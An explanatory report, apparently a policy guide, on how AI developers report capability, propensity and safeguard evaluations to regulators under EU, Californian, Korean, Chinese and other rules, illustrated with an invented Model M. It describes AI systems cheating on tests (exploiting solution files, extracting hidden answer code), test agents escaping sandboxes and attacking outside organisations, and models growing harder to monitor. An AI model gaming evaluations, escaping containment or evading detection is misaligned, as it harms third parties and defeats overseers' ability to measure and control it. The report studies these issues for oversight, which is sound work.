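# How to report and interpret AI capability and safety evaluations in regulatory submissions

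## What evaluation results are and what a regulator has to decide from them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system, with defined tasks, conditions and scoring. In the simplest kind, an evaluator gives a language model a set of questions and counts the correct answers. In more elaborate kinds, the model carries out a long task on a computer, or volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help. Developers rely on such tests because they cannot tell what a new model can do by inspecting it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that no tools yet exist for understanding a model fully, so people have to estimate its abilities from indirect tests and expert judgement.

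Governments now ask AI developers for evaluation results. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign the code give the EU AI Office, which supervises these models, a Model Report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. Other jurisdictions have their own requirements. Under any of these laws, regulators face the difficulty of judging what may happen once people use a model from how it behaved in a test.

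### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. The European Commission's Code lists capabilities that may create large-scale risk, including offensive hacking, help with chemical or biological weapons, evading human oversight and automating AI research. Human uplift studies, which are also capability evaluations, compare how well people do a task with the model and with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search.

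*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines propensity as what a model tends to do. The Code's examples include making up facts, discriminatory bias and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. Capability is a poor guide to propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models access to dangerous tools to see whether they would use them, and found that general capability and safe behaviour were only weakly related. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had low rates of misuse under standard tests, at 2.2% and 7.8%, but under pressure even models that had looked safe reached rates of up to 59.3%. An evaluator can establish a capability by getting the model to perform the task, but a propensity is a rate, and a regulator needs to know the conditions under which it was measured to interpret it.

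Safeguard evaluations test protections, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs, to see whether they hold. Under the Code, developers must test their safeguards against attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a refusal) or retraining the model to comply. They must also consider how likely the protections are to weaken in future.

Capability and safeguard evaluations usually need different versions of the same model. Capability tests count refusals as wrong answers, so a well-protected model can look less able than it is. The Code therefore gives evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and requires developers to pay for the engineering work of finding refusals that have lowered a score. A high capability score from this version does not show that a member of the public could get the same answers, and a model may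 still have the ability even if its safeguards test well.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A company builds a system around the model by adding standing instructions, search and other tools, filters, an interface, and perhaps a person who checks the work. The Code's duties apply to models, but it also asks developers to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software others will put the model into and the computing power it will have there. The word "model" is also imprecise, since one model may exist in many versions with different fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), tools and safeguards.

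Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates four things that a claim about "the model" can conflate: its answers on a test, the output of a product built from it, the work after a human has reviewed that output, and the consequences. In his example, vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucination because the tools looked up real documents before answering. Researchers tested the tools and measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had inferred how the tools would behave from how they were built, but only a test of the tools themselves could have supported the claim.

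### An invented case

This report's running example is Model M, which is invented, as are its developer and all its numbers. The developer worries that M could help someone carry out dangerous biological work. Someone with written instructions may still fail because they lack the skill to work out why an experiment went wrong, so the developer tests M on 100 private questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. A version of M without safeguards gets 83 right, and human experts average 74. Before the test, the developer set a risk threshold of 80, the score at which it must add safeguards or hold the model back.

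### From answers to a judgement of risk

A complete submission about M has four layers. People often call any of them "the results", and much confusion follows from that.

| Layer | What it contains for model M | Step to the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | M's 100 answers, with transcripts and records of any actions it took | Scoring |
| Scored results | 83 of 100 correct; expert average 74 | Generalisation and extrapolation |
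| Interpretation | A reasoned statement of how well M can troubleshoot protocols, and with what limits | Decision |
| Risk assessment | A judgement of how likely and how severe harm from M is, and whether that is acceptable | |

The names of the steps come from educational testing. The measurement theorist Michael Kane treated the reasoning from a candidate's answers to a decision about the candidate as a chain of inferences, each needing its own evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026) applies this scheme to AI agents, with four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

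Scoring turns answers into numbers, but a score covers only what the marker checked. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes this point about professional tasks, where graders often examine a fraction of the finished work. Suppose M's markers looked only for the right cause of each failed experiment. M could then name the cause, recommend a useless remedy, and still get full credit.

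Generalisation extends the score from these 100 questions to others of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together suffice for it: the model must be independent of the test data, which rules out training on the questions; the questions must be independent draws from one population; and there must be enough of them. Extrapolation reaches further, to tasks unlike the ones in the test, such as helping a person whose culture has died overnight. For such steps Freiesleben and Zezulka write

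$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where *M(F)* is the measurement on a set of models *F* (the *M* here stands for "measurement" and has nothing to do with model M), *A* the additional assumptions and *I* the inference. Someone who submits only a score has supplied *M(F)* and left the regulator to guess at *A*. On their account the developer should state the intended inference, set out the conditions under which it holds, give the evidence for and against each, and then narrow the claim to what the evidence will bear.

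The decision also depends on who might want to misuse M, what else they would need, how bad the outcome would be, and how well the safeguards work, none of which a test of M can establish. Even if every step is sound on its own, the whole argument may not be, because, as Reynolds shows, two well-supported findings can concern different objects. For example, M's developer might add a careful study of how students perform in a laboratory with the finished product. That study would concern M with its safeguards on, whereas the 83 concerns M with them off. Neither finding can be used as a premise for the other unless somebody shows how the two versions are related.

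### Validity and reproducibility

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The concept began in psychology, where researchers wanted to test for traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. Gekker and colleagues give an example from computer security, in which an evaluator hides a flaw in code and asks the model to find and exploit it. If the same task was in the model's training data, the model may recall the solution, in which case the evaluator does not learn whether it can discover new flaws. M's questions could have the same fault if published troubleshooting guides contain the answers.

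Weak construct validity is common. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly under half came with no reported justification or evidence of validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models in the same order. Agreement among safety benchmarks was often weak, and some benchmarks agreed more closely with those in the same format than with those on the same subject. Two developers who each report a good score for "bias" may therefore have measured different things.

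**Internal validity** means a result is accurate within the test itself and free of errors in method. The AAIMES Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from ten governments and government bodies that work on AI testing, describes models that score highly by finding solution files left in the test environment. Such a result is invalid even though the passes are counted correctly, because the models did not solve the tasks themselves.

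**External validity** is the degree to which a test result predicts behaviour outside the test. The questions given to M describe each failed experiment in writing, so whoever wrote them has already picked out the details that matter. A novice at a laboratory bench would have to notice those details before asking M anything.

Recht and colleagues measured how far scores can shift in image recognition by rebuilding the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who recount this result, conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about how often a model will be right. This should concern anyone who works with risk thresholds, because a threshold such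 as a score of 80 depends on the less secure kind of claim.

**Reproducibility** means that others can repeat the evaluation under the same conditions and get consistent results. The AAIMES Network warns that two hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so a second laboratory could test "M" and get a different score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that a benchmark can yield the same score every time and still miss much of what it should cover. If the questions put to M can be answered from memory, every laboratory that repeats the test may get 83 without measuring how well M troubleshoots.

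### What "83" leaves out

A regulator could conclude from the number alone that a grader marked 83 of M's answers correct on one occasion. If she also knows the threshold, she could add that M passed the one the developer set, which is a good reason to look closer. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian ministry responsible for industry and science, gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100. That range includes the threshold of 80, so even the pass is less certain than it appears.

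ISED Canada proposes that evaluators report at least the purpose of a test, its method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. For M, a regulator would still need to know:

- what the questions ask, who wrote them, and whether M could have met them in training;
- how the markers judged an answer, and whether anyone checked the marking;
- which version of M sat the test, with what prompts, tools and number of attempts, and how hard the evaluators tried to bring out its best;
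- whether M refused, cheated or misread any questions;
- how many experts took part, in what field, and whether they could look things up;
- how the version on sale behaves, with its safeguards on;
- why the developer chose 80, and what it had promised to do above it;
- who ran the test, and what they stood to gain from the answer.

### Who takes part and what they decide

The developer usually runs most of the tests. It knows the model best and has the most to lose from a bad result. External evaluators can repeat or extend the work, but the European Commission's Code counts them as independent only if they do not depend on the developer for money, operations or management and reach their conclusions free of its control. The regulator reads the results from both, while the public sees less. Under the Code, developers publish summaries of their Model Reports where these are needed to assess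 or reduce the risks, and they may remove details that would weaken the safeguards or expose commercial secrets. The questions used to test M would probably stay private in any case, since publishing them could help a would-be attacker and would let the answers leak into the training data of later models. Companies that build products on M also have evidence of how it behaves in use, and Reynolds stresses that no single party observes the whole chain from test to consequence.

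A regulator reviewing M's submission may accept it, ask for more information, order changes such as stronger filters or a repeated test, or restrict the model's release. The regulator's powers depend on the law, and these choices require different amounts of evidence. A score of 83 without supporting detail is enough to justify asking for transcripts, which takes little effort, and signatories of the Code must in any case keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results ready for the AI Office. Keeping M off the market because of that score alone would be hard to defend.

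Gekker and colleagues note that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a harmful release, while one that is too strict can needlessly hold back a useful model and lead people to ignore the next warning. They want developers and experts to agree on thresholds while designing the test, before there are results to argue over. They think a good threshold is convenient to measure, corresponds strongly to the threat, and leaves experts in little doubt about whether a model has crossed it. M's developer did set its threshold in advance, and correct answers are easy to count. But with only 100 questions, experts could reasonably disagree about whether M's true level is above the threshold, and the developer has not yet explained why 80 correct answers, rather than 60 or 95, should mark the point at which M becomes useful to an attacker.

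## What developers must submit, by jurisdiction

In the European Union, Model M's developer would have to submit material from all four layers. In California, it would mostly publish summaries. In China, it would have to meet fixed pass rates, though on a different kind of test from the one where M scored 83.

### Who must report in the European Union

The AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies or other bodies that develop such a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market. Its rules on evaluation cover only models with "systemic risk", which is risk that comes with the most powerful capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the law presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single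 arithmetic steps), a threshold now under review, and that developers must notify the Commission of these models.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties also apply to a model used only internally if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others. Firms that fine-tune someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases.

*Article 55*, in AI Act Documents' web copy of the official text, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to document that testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Incident reports are the only documents that Article 55 requires developers to submit without being asked.

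Article 53 and Annex XI require developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the regulator on request. For models with systemic risk, Section 2 of the annex requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, developers must also describe their adversarial testing, any fine-tuning or other adaptation, and how the software components fit together. For M, the AI Office would receive the score of 83 and a description of how the test worked. The annex does not require developers to submit M's answers or an argument that the risk is acceptable.

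The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the consolidated text with the changes marked.

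### What the Model Report must contain

The European Commission's Code of Practice goes much further than the annex. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out what signatories must put in the Model Report.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to submit its risk assessment, with a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable. The justification must include the safety margins, which allow for error in the assessment and for later changes. The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, describe how it decided to proceed, and say whether governments, external evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

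M scored above its threshold of 80 on the troubleshooting test, so its developer could not use that result to justify release. The developer would have to argue that M's safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable, and then state what would undermine that argument. Examples might be a published jailbreak that reliably defeats the filters, or a new tool that lets M read photographs of a failed experiment, so that a novice no longer has to describe the problem in words. The developer must update the report if any of the conditions it named occurs.

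The evidence comes under Measure 7.3. Developers must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and for each evaluation explain:

- how they ran it, and what tests and tasks it contained;
- how they scored it;
- how they elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these exist, and across model versions and test settings.

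M's developer would therefore have to report the expert average of 74 beside M's 83, along with any scores from the version with safeguards. The word "relevant" lets the developer decide first which results to include. If M had done badly on an earlier set of questions that the developer later dropped as flawed, the developer might leave out that result in good faith, even though the regulator might have wanted to see it.

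Developers must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently. M gave 17 wrong answers out of 100, so there is about a 39% chance that five answers drawn at random would all be correct, and a reviewer would learn nothing about how M fails. The Code partly makes up for this by letting the AI Office ask for a larger random sample and by requiring developers to include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

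The rest of Measure 7.3 requires developers to relate the scores to harm. They must describe how they identified the risks, how probable and severe they estimate those risks to be, and what they assume about how people will use the model. They must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when fully elicited. They must also describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, as well as their security measures and the attackers these are meant to stop. Finally, they must outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, which gives the AI Office some warning if, for instance, M's developer intends to train the next version on laboratory data.

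Under Measure 7.1, developers must describe in general terms the model's design, training, capabilities and propensities, and its expected uses, including any use in building or testing other models. They must list the versions on the market and say how their risks and safeguards differ. They must also specify how they intend the model to behave, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user's message) and the topics it should refuse. These details let a reader compare the version that scored 83 with the version on sale.

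Under Measure 7.4, developers include any available reports from the independent evaluators and security reviewers who examined the model, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators and reviewers control the publication of their findings, and including a report does not imply that the developer endorses it. A developer that used no external evaluators must justify that decision. If it did use them, it must explain its choice of evaluators and either describe the access and resources it gave them or have them send that information directly to the AI Office.

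Measure 7.5 concerns changes that affect more than one model, such as a training method that makes large models much cheaper to build, or a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. Such information may have little bearing on M's own risk, but the AI Office could learn from it that a monitoring method used across the industry is becoming less useful.

### Deadlines, access and records

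Most of the Code's deadlines depend on when the developer places the model on the market. The first document due is the Safety and Security Framework, the developer's standing plan for assessing and managing risk across its models.

| Document | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Confirmed within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release; access for the AI Office within five business days of confirmation |
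| Model Report | By the time of release |
| Full Model Report after an agreed delay | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of a confirmed update |
| First report of a serious incident | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
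| Final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

Developers may take the extra 15 business days only if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification under Measure 7.2 and the information under Measure 7.5, but it need not contain the test results under Measure 7.3. So M might be on sale for up to three weeks while the AI Office has the argument that it is safe enough but not the test results that support it.

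Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. Small and medium-sized firms may provide less detail. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what developers submit, including trade secrets.

Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep their fuller records for at least ten years after release. These records cover the evaluations, the model's architecture, its integration into other systems, and the safety mitigations. Signatories must also be able to document the key decisions in their risk assessment, but they need not compile this material until it is requested. If M's developer had left an evaluation out of its report as irrelevant, the AI Office could look for it in these records.

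The public summary under Measure 10.2 needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations, so it can leave out raw outputs and scores. A developer can skip the summary if the model is, by the Code's criteria, at least as safe as a reference model that has already gone through the full process.

### Developers that have not signed the Code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Article 55, as published by AI Act Documents, lets a developer comply instead with a European harmonised standard once one exists. A developer that does so is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. A developer that relies on neither the Code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

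The Act does not define what would be adequate. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that developers that have not signed the Code compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warn that these developers may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore likely to shape the submissions of companies that rejected it. If M's developer had not signed, it could offer the AI Office access to all 100 transcripts in a secure room instead of five random samples, but it would have to justify that arrangement itself. Signatories are not fully protected either, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

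### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines. AI Act Documents' *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August governs how developers give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how proceedings open and close, according to AI Act Documents' *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, says the Commission should specify the technical means and conditions of access.

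The first requests for information went out later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, adds that the Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

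Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports these figures and adds that the Commission sent guidance on external evaluation with the requests. Virkkunen told ECO that the safety questions covered how companies had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

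The Commission then turned to tests that had caused harm. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered the number of incidents, any effects in the EU, and changes the companies had made to their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

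Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This problem is more basic than a missing score, because a developer cannot report an event it has not noticed. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, civil society groups say that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

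Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The argument that it does not has a basis in the text, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules do not apply during testing, but become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The definition and Article 55 can be reconciled if the duty to assess risks applies to models that eventually go on sale and covers how they were developed. That reading is harder to apply to a model that never leaves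 the laboratory.

Some press reports in October described an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not fined either company over the incidents, so developers still have no decision from which to judge how good a submission must be.

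### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest requirements. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", broadly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping with biological weapons.

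These large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. By the time they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. The statute does not require raw outputs or specify how much numerical detail a summary needs. M's developer might comply by writing that it had tested M on laboratory troubleshooting, found that M exceeded its threshold, and added safeguards that in its view made the risk acceptable.

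Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A short summary may be lawful, but it could still be misleading if it is selective.

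New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. Like that law, it relies on published safety frameworks, but it gives developers less time to report incidents (72 hours). It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

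In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor who could see M's transcripts and the marking scheme might discover that the graders had ignored useless remedies, which a reader could not learn from a public summary. The value of an audit will depend on whether auditors may examine the evidence behind a developer's claims or only check that the developer followed its own procedures.

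The federal government may still override these laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to pre-empt them. Only Congress or a court can set aside a state statute, so the order alone does not release M's developer from any of these duties.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Developers of systems whose training exceeded 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act requires evidence that the developer has managed the system's risks, but does not itself prescribe tests, scores or samples of output. The maximum fine is 30 million won, a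 little over $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

In China, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment from providers whose services to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people. That description fits most public chatbots. Providers file the assessment, the test questions they used and the keywords they block through the provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China.

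Both versions of the Chinese standard set numeric pass rates. The first, a technical document of February 2024 known as TC260-003, specifies that providers build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sample at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 succeeded this document in November 2025.

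Of the regimes described here, this one comes closest to determining compliance by test scores. But someone still has to judge whether each answer is acceptable, and GB/T denotes a recommended standard, so its force depends on how the regulator uses it. The tests cover unlawful or politically forbidden content, discrimination, and infringement of people's rights, which are matters of propensity and safeguards. They don't measure the capability that worries M's developer, so M could pass every test and still be able to help an attacker whose experiment had failed.

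### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | When | Layers demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act alone | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | On request; serious incidents without undue delay | Scored results and methods; other evidence of compliance on request |
| EU, Code of Practice | Signatories, to the AI Office; summary to the public where necessary | By release, with updates | All four, with at least five random samples per relevant evaluation |
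| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers, to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | At release; about every three months for internal use | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the public and the state | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Mainly the approach to risk assessment, in published frameworks |
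| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers, to an auditor | Annually from 2028 | Dependent on the scope of the audit |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, to the Ministry of Science and ICT | Throughout the system's life | Results of risk assessment and management |
| China, Interim Measures | Providers of public services that could influence opinion, to the Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | Scored results against fixed pass rates, with the test questions and a written assessment |

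## Whether raw results are enough

Chinese providers can meet much of their standard with pass rates, whereas signatories of the European Code must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some people prefer raw results, meaning a test's outputs and scores without commentary, because they distrust an argument written by the developer. Others doubt that anyone can interpret a score without such an argument. Scores cannot support a decision by themselves, but a regulator has little reason to believe an interpretation without seeing the evidence for it.

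### The case for raw results

A developer profits when regulators think its model is safe, and it can benefit from writing its own commentary without lying. For example, Model M's developer could describe a score of 83 as "comparable with human experts" or "well above the expert average of 74". Both descriptions fit the score, but the first would worry a reader less.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They list companies that used flawed or selective evidence to mislead the public about safety, including tobacco companies and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. In AI, they point to companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared a new model with competitors' outdated scores. Those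 cases concerned general performance, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that the same could happen in safety testing.

Outputs also allow someone else to redo the analysis. Suppose a biologist at the AI Office re-marks M's 100 answers, requires a workable remedy as well as the right cause, and rejects 12 of the 83 that passed. M's score falls to 71, which is below the threshold of 80. Before comparing M with the experts, she would have to re-mark their answers by the same rule, which she could do if she had them. She could not have learned this from the developer's conclusions, however honest they were. As methods improve, later reviewers can also apply better marking schemes to the old answers.

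Even when others have access to the data, the developer still has influence because it chose which tests to run. The data may also be misleading from the start. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. The cars' software recognised the test and reduced emissions until it ended, so the readings were real but were a poor guide to emissions on the road. Re-analysing those readings alone would not have exposed the fraud.

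### The case for an interpretation

A score means little without its purpose and conditions, as with M's score of 83. Whether a result is good can also depend on the purpose. The AAIMES Network mentions software that screens job applicants. One employer may want to avoid missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out unqualified ones. The same decisions could satisfy the first employer but not the second.

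McCaslin and colleagues argue that developers are often in the best position to interpret the results because they know both the system and how the test went. For example, on two chemical and biological tests, the version of OpenAI's o1 with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the extra training used to remove refusals may have damaged the model's performance, but a regulator who saw only the scores might suspect a clerical error. If something similar happened to M, its score of 83 would understate what it can do, and the engineers who retrained it would be the most likely to know.

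This argument assumes that the developer's staff had time to think, but McCaslin and colleagues say that in some past releases staff had only hours or days to consider the results before deployment. They also say that outsiders cannot judge a developer's conclusion unless the developer explains how the evidence led there. The developer's knowledge is therefore a reason to require its reasoning, but not to take its conclusion on trust.

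Regulators also have limited staff. One biologist could re-mark M's 100 short answers in a few days, but if a test has a model work on a computer for hours, each attempt can produce a log of thousands of actions. Filing more documents does not necessarily help, as the Commission found with the companies' incident reports. With an interpretation, a small team can at least see which claims matter and which transcripts to read first.

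### Submitting each layer separately

A developer can submit all four layers separately instead of choosing between the two. A regulator can then accept M's answers but reject the marking, or accept the score of 83 but deny that it shows much about laboratory work. She can also agree with the developer about what M can do and still find the risk unacceptable. The Code separates material in roughly this way, with the justification under Measure 7.2 and the test results under Measure 7.3.

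The wording also has to keep results separate from interpretation. Stating in the results section that M "solved 83 laboratory problems" implies that the 83 answers were correct, whereas "the markers accepted 83 of 100 answers" reports only the markers' decisions.

Circulating complete outputs can be dangerous because M's best answers might help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This keeps the answers private, but other readers have to trust that body's judgement.

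### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating runs

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, faced these questions in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

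To get from passes and failures to a time horizon, METR fits a curve of the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where *P(t)* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Results on the longest tasks matter a great deal for a strong model, because they show whether its success rate has begun to fall.

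GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested with the same harness, the software that runs a model through a test and supplies its prompts and tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules for handling runs in which it cheated.

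| Rule for cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the reader has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Exploiting the test is as good as doing the work |

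The highest estimate, 270 hours or nearly seven working weeks, is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in all three cases. It is also far longer than any task in the test, so it depends on the curve keeping its shape where there are no data. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

If OpenAI had submitted only raw scores, they would have led readers towards the highest estimate, because a grader that checks the final answer will pass a successful cheat. Complete transcripts would be much better, because a reader could look for cheating and choose her own rule for scoring it. But the Code's minimum of five random samples might not include any cheating.

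An interpretation without the data could mislead in the other direction. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, and Transformer notes that the resulting 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A developer that wanted to stay under a risk threshold could report only this number and truthfully say it had followed the standard method, leaving the regulator unaware that a different rule gave 270 hours.

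No single rule for scoring cheating runs is right for every purpose. Counting them as failures may understate the model's skill, since it might have been able to finish the task honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures programming skill poorly, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can get around restrictions would treat the cheating as her main evidence.

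METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader with every transcript from the time-horizon test would still lack this evidence. METR states its grounds separately from its three estimates, so a reader can accept the estimates and still doubt the conclusion, for instance because some of the evidence came from the company under evaluation.

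The cheating also needed interpretation. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents, since this suggests the company would also notice more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A regulator who saw only a table in which cheating fell from one model to the next would probably be less worried. METR says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out which interpretation is correct, and testing before release does not normally give them that access.

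### Choices made before any number exists

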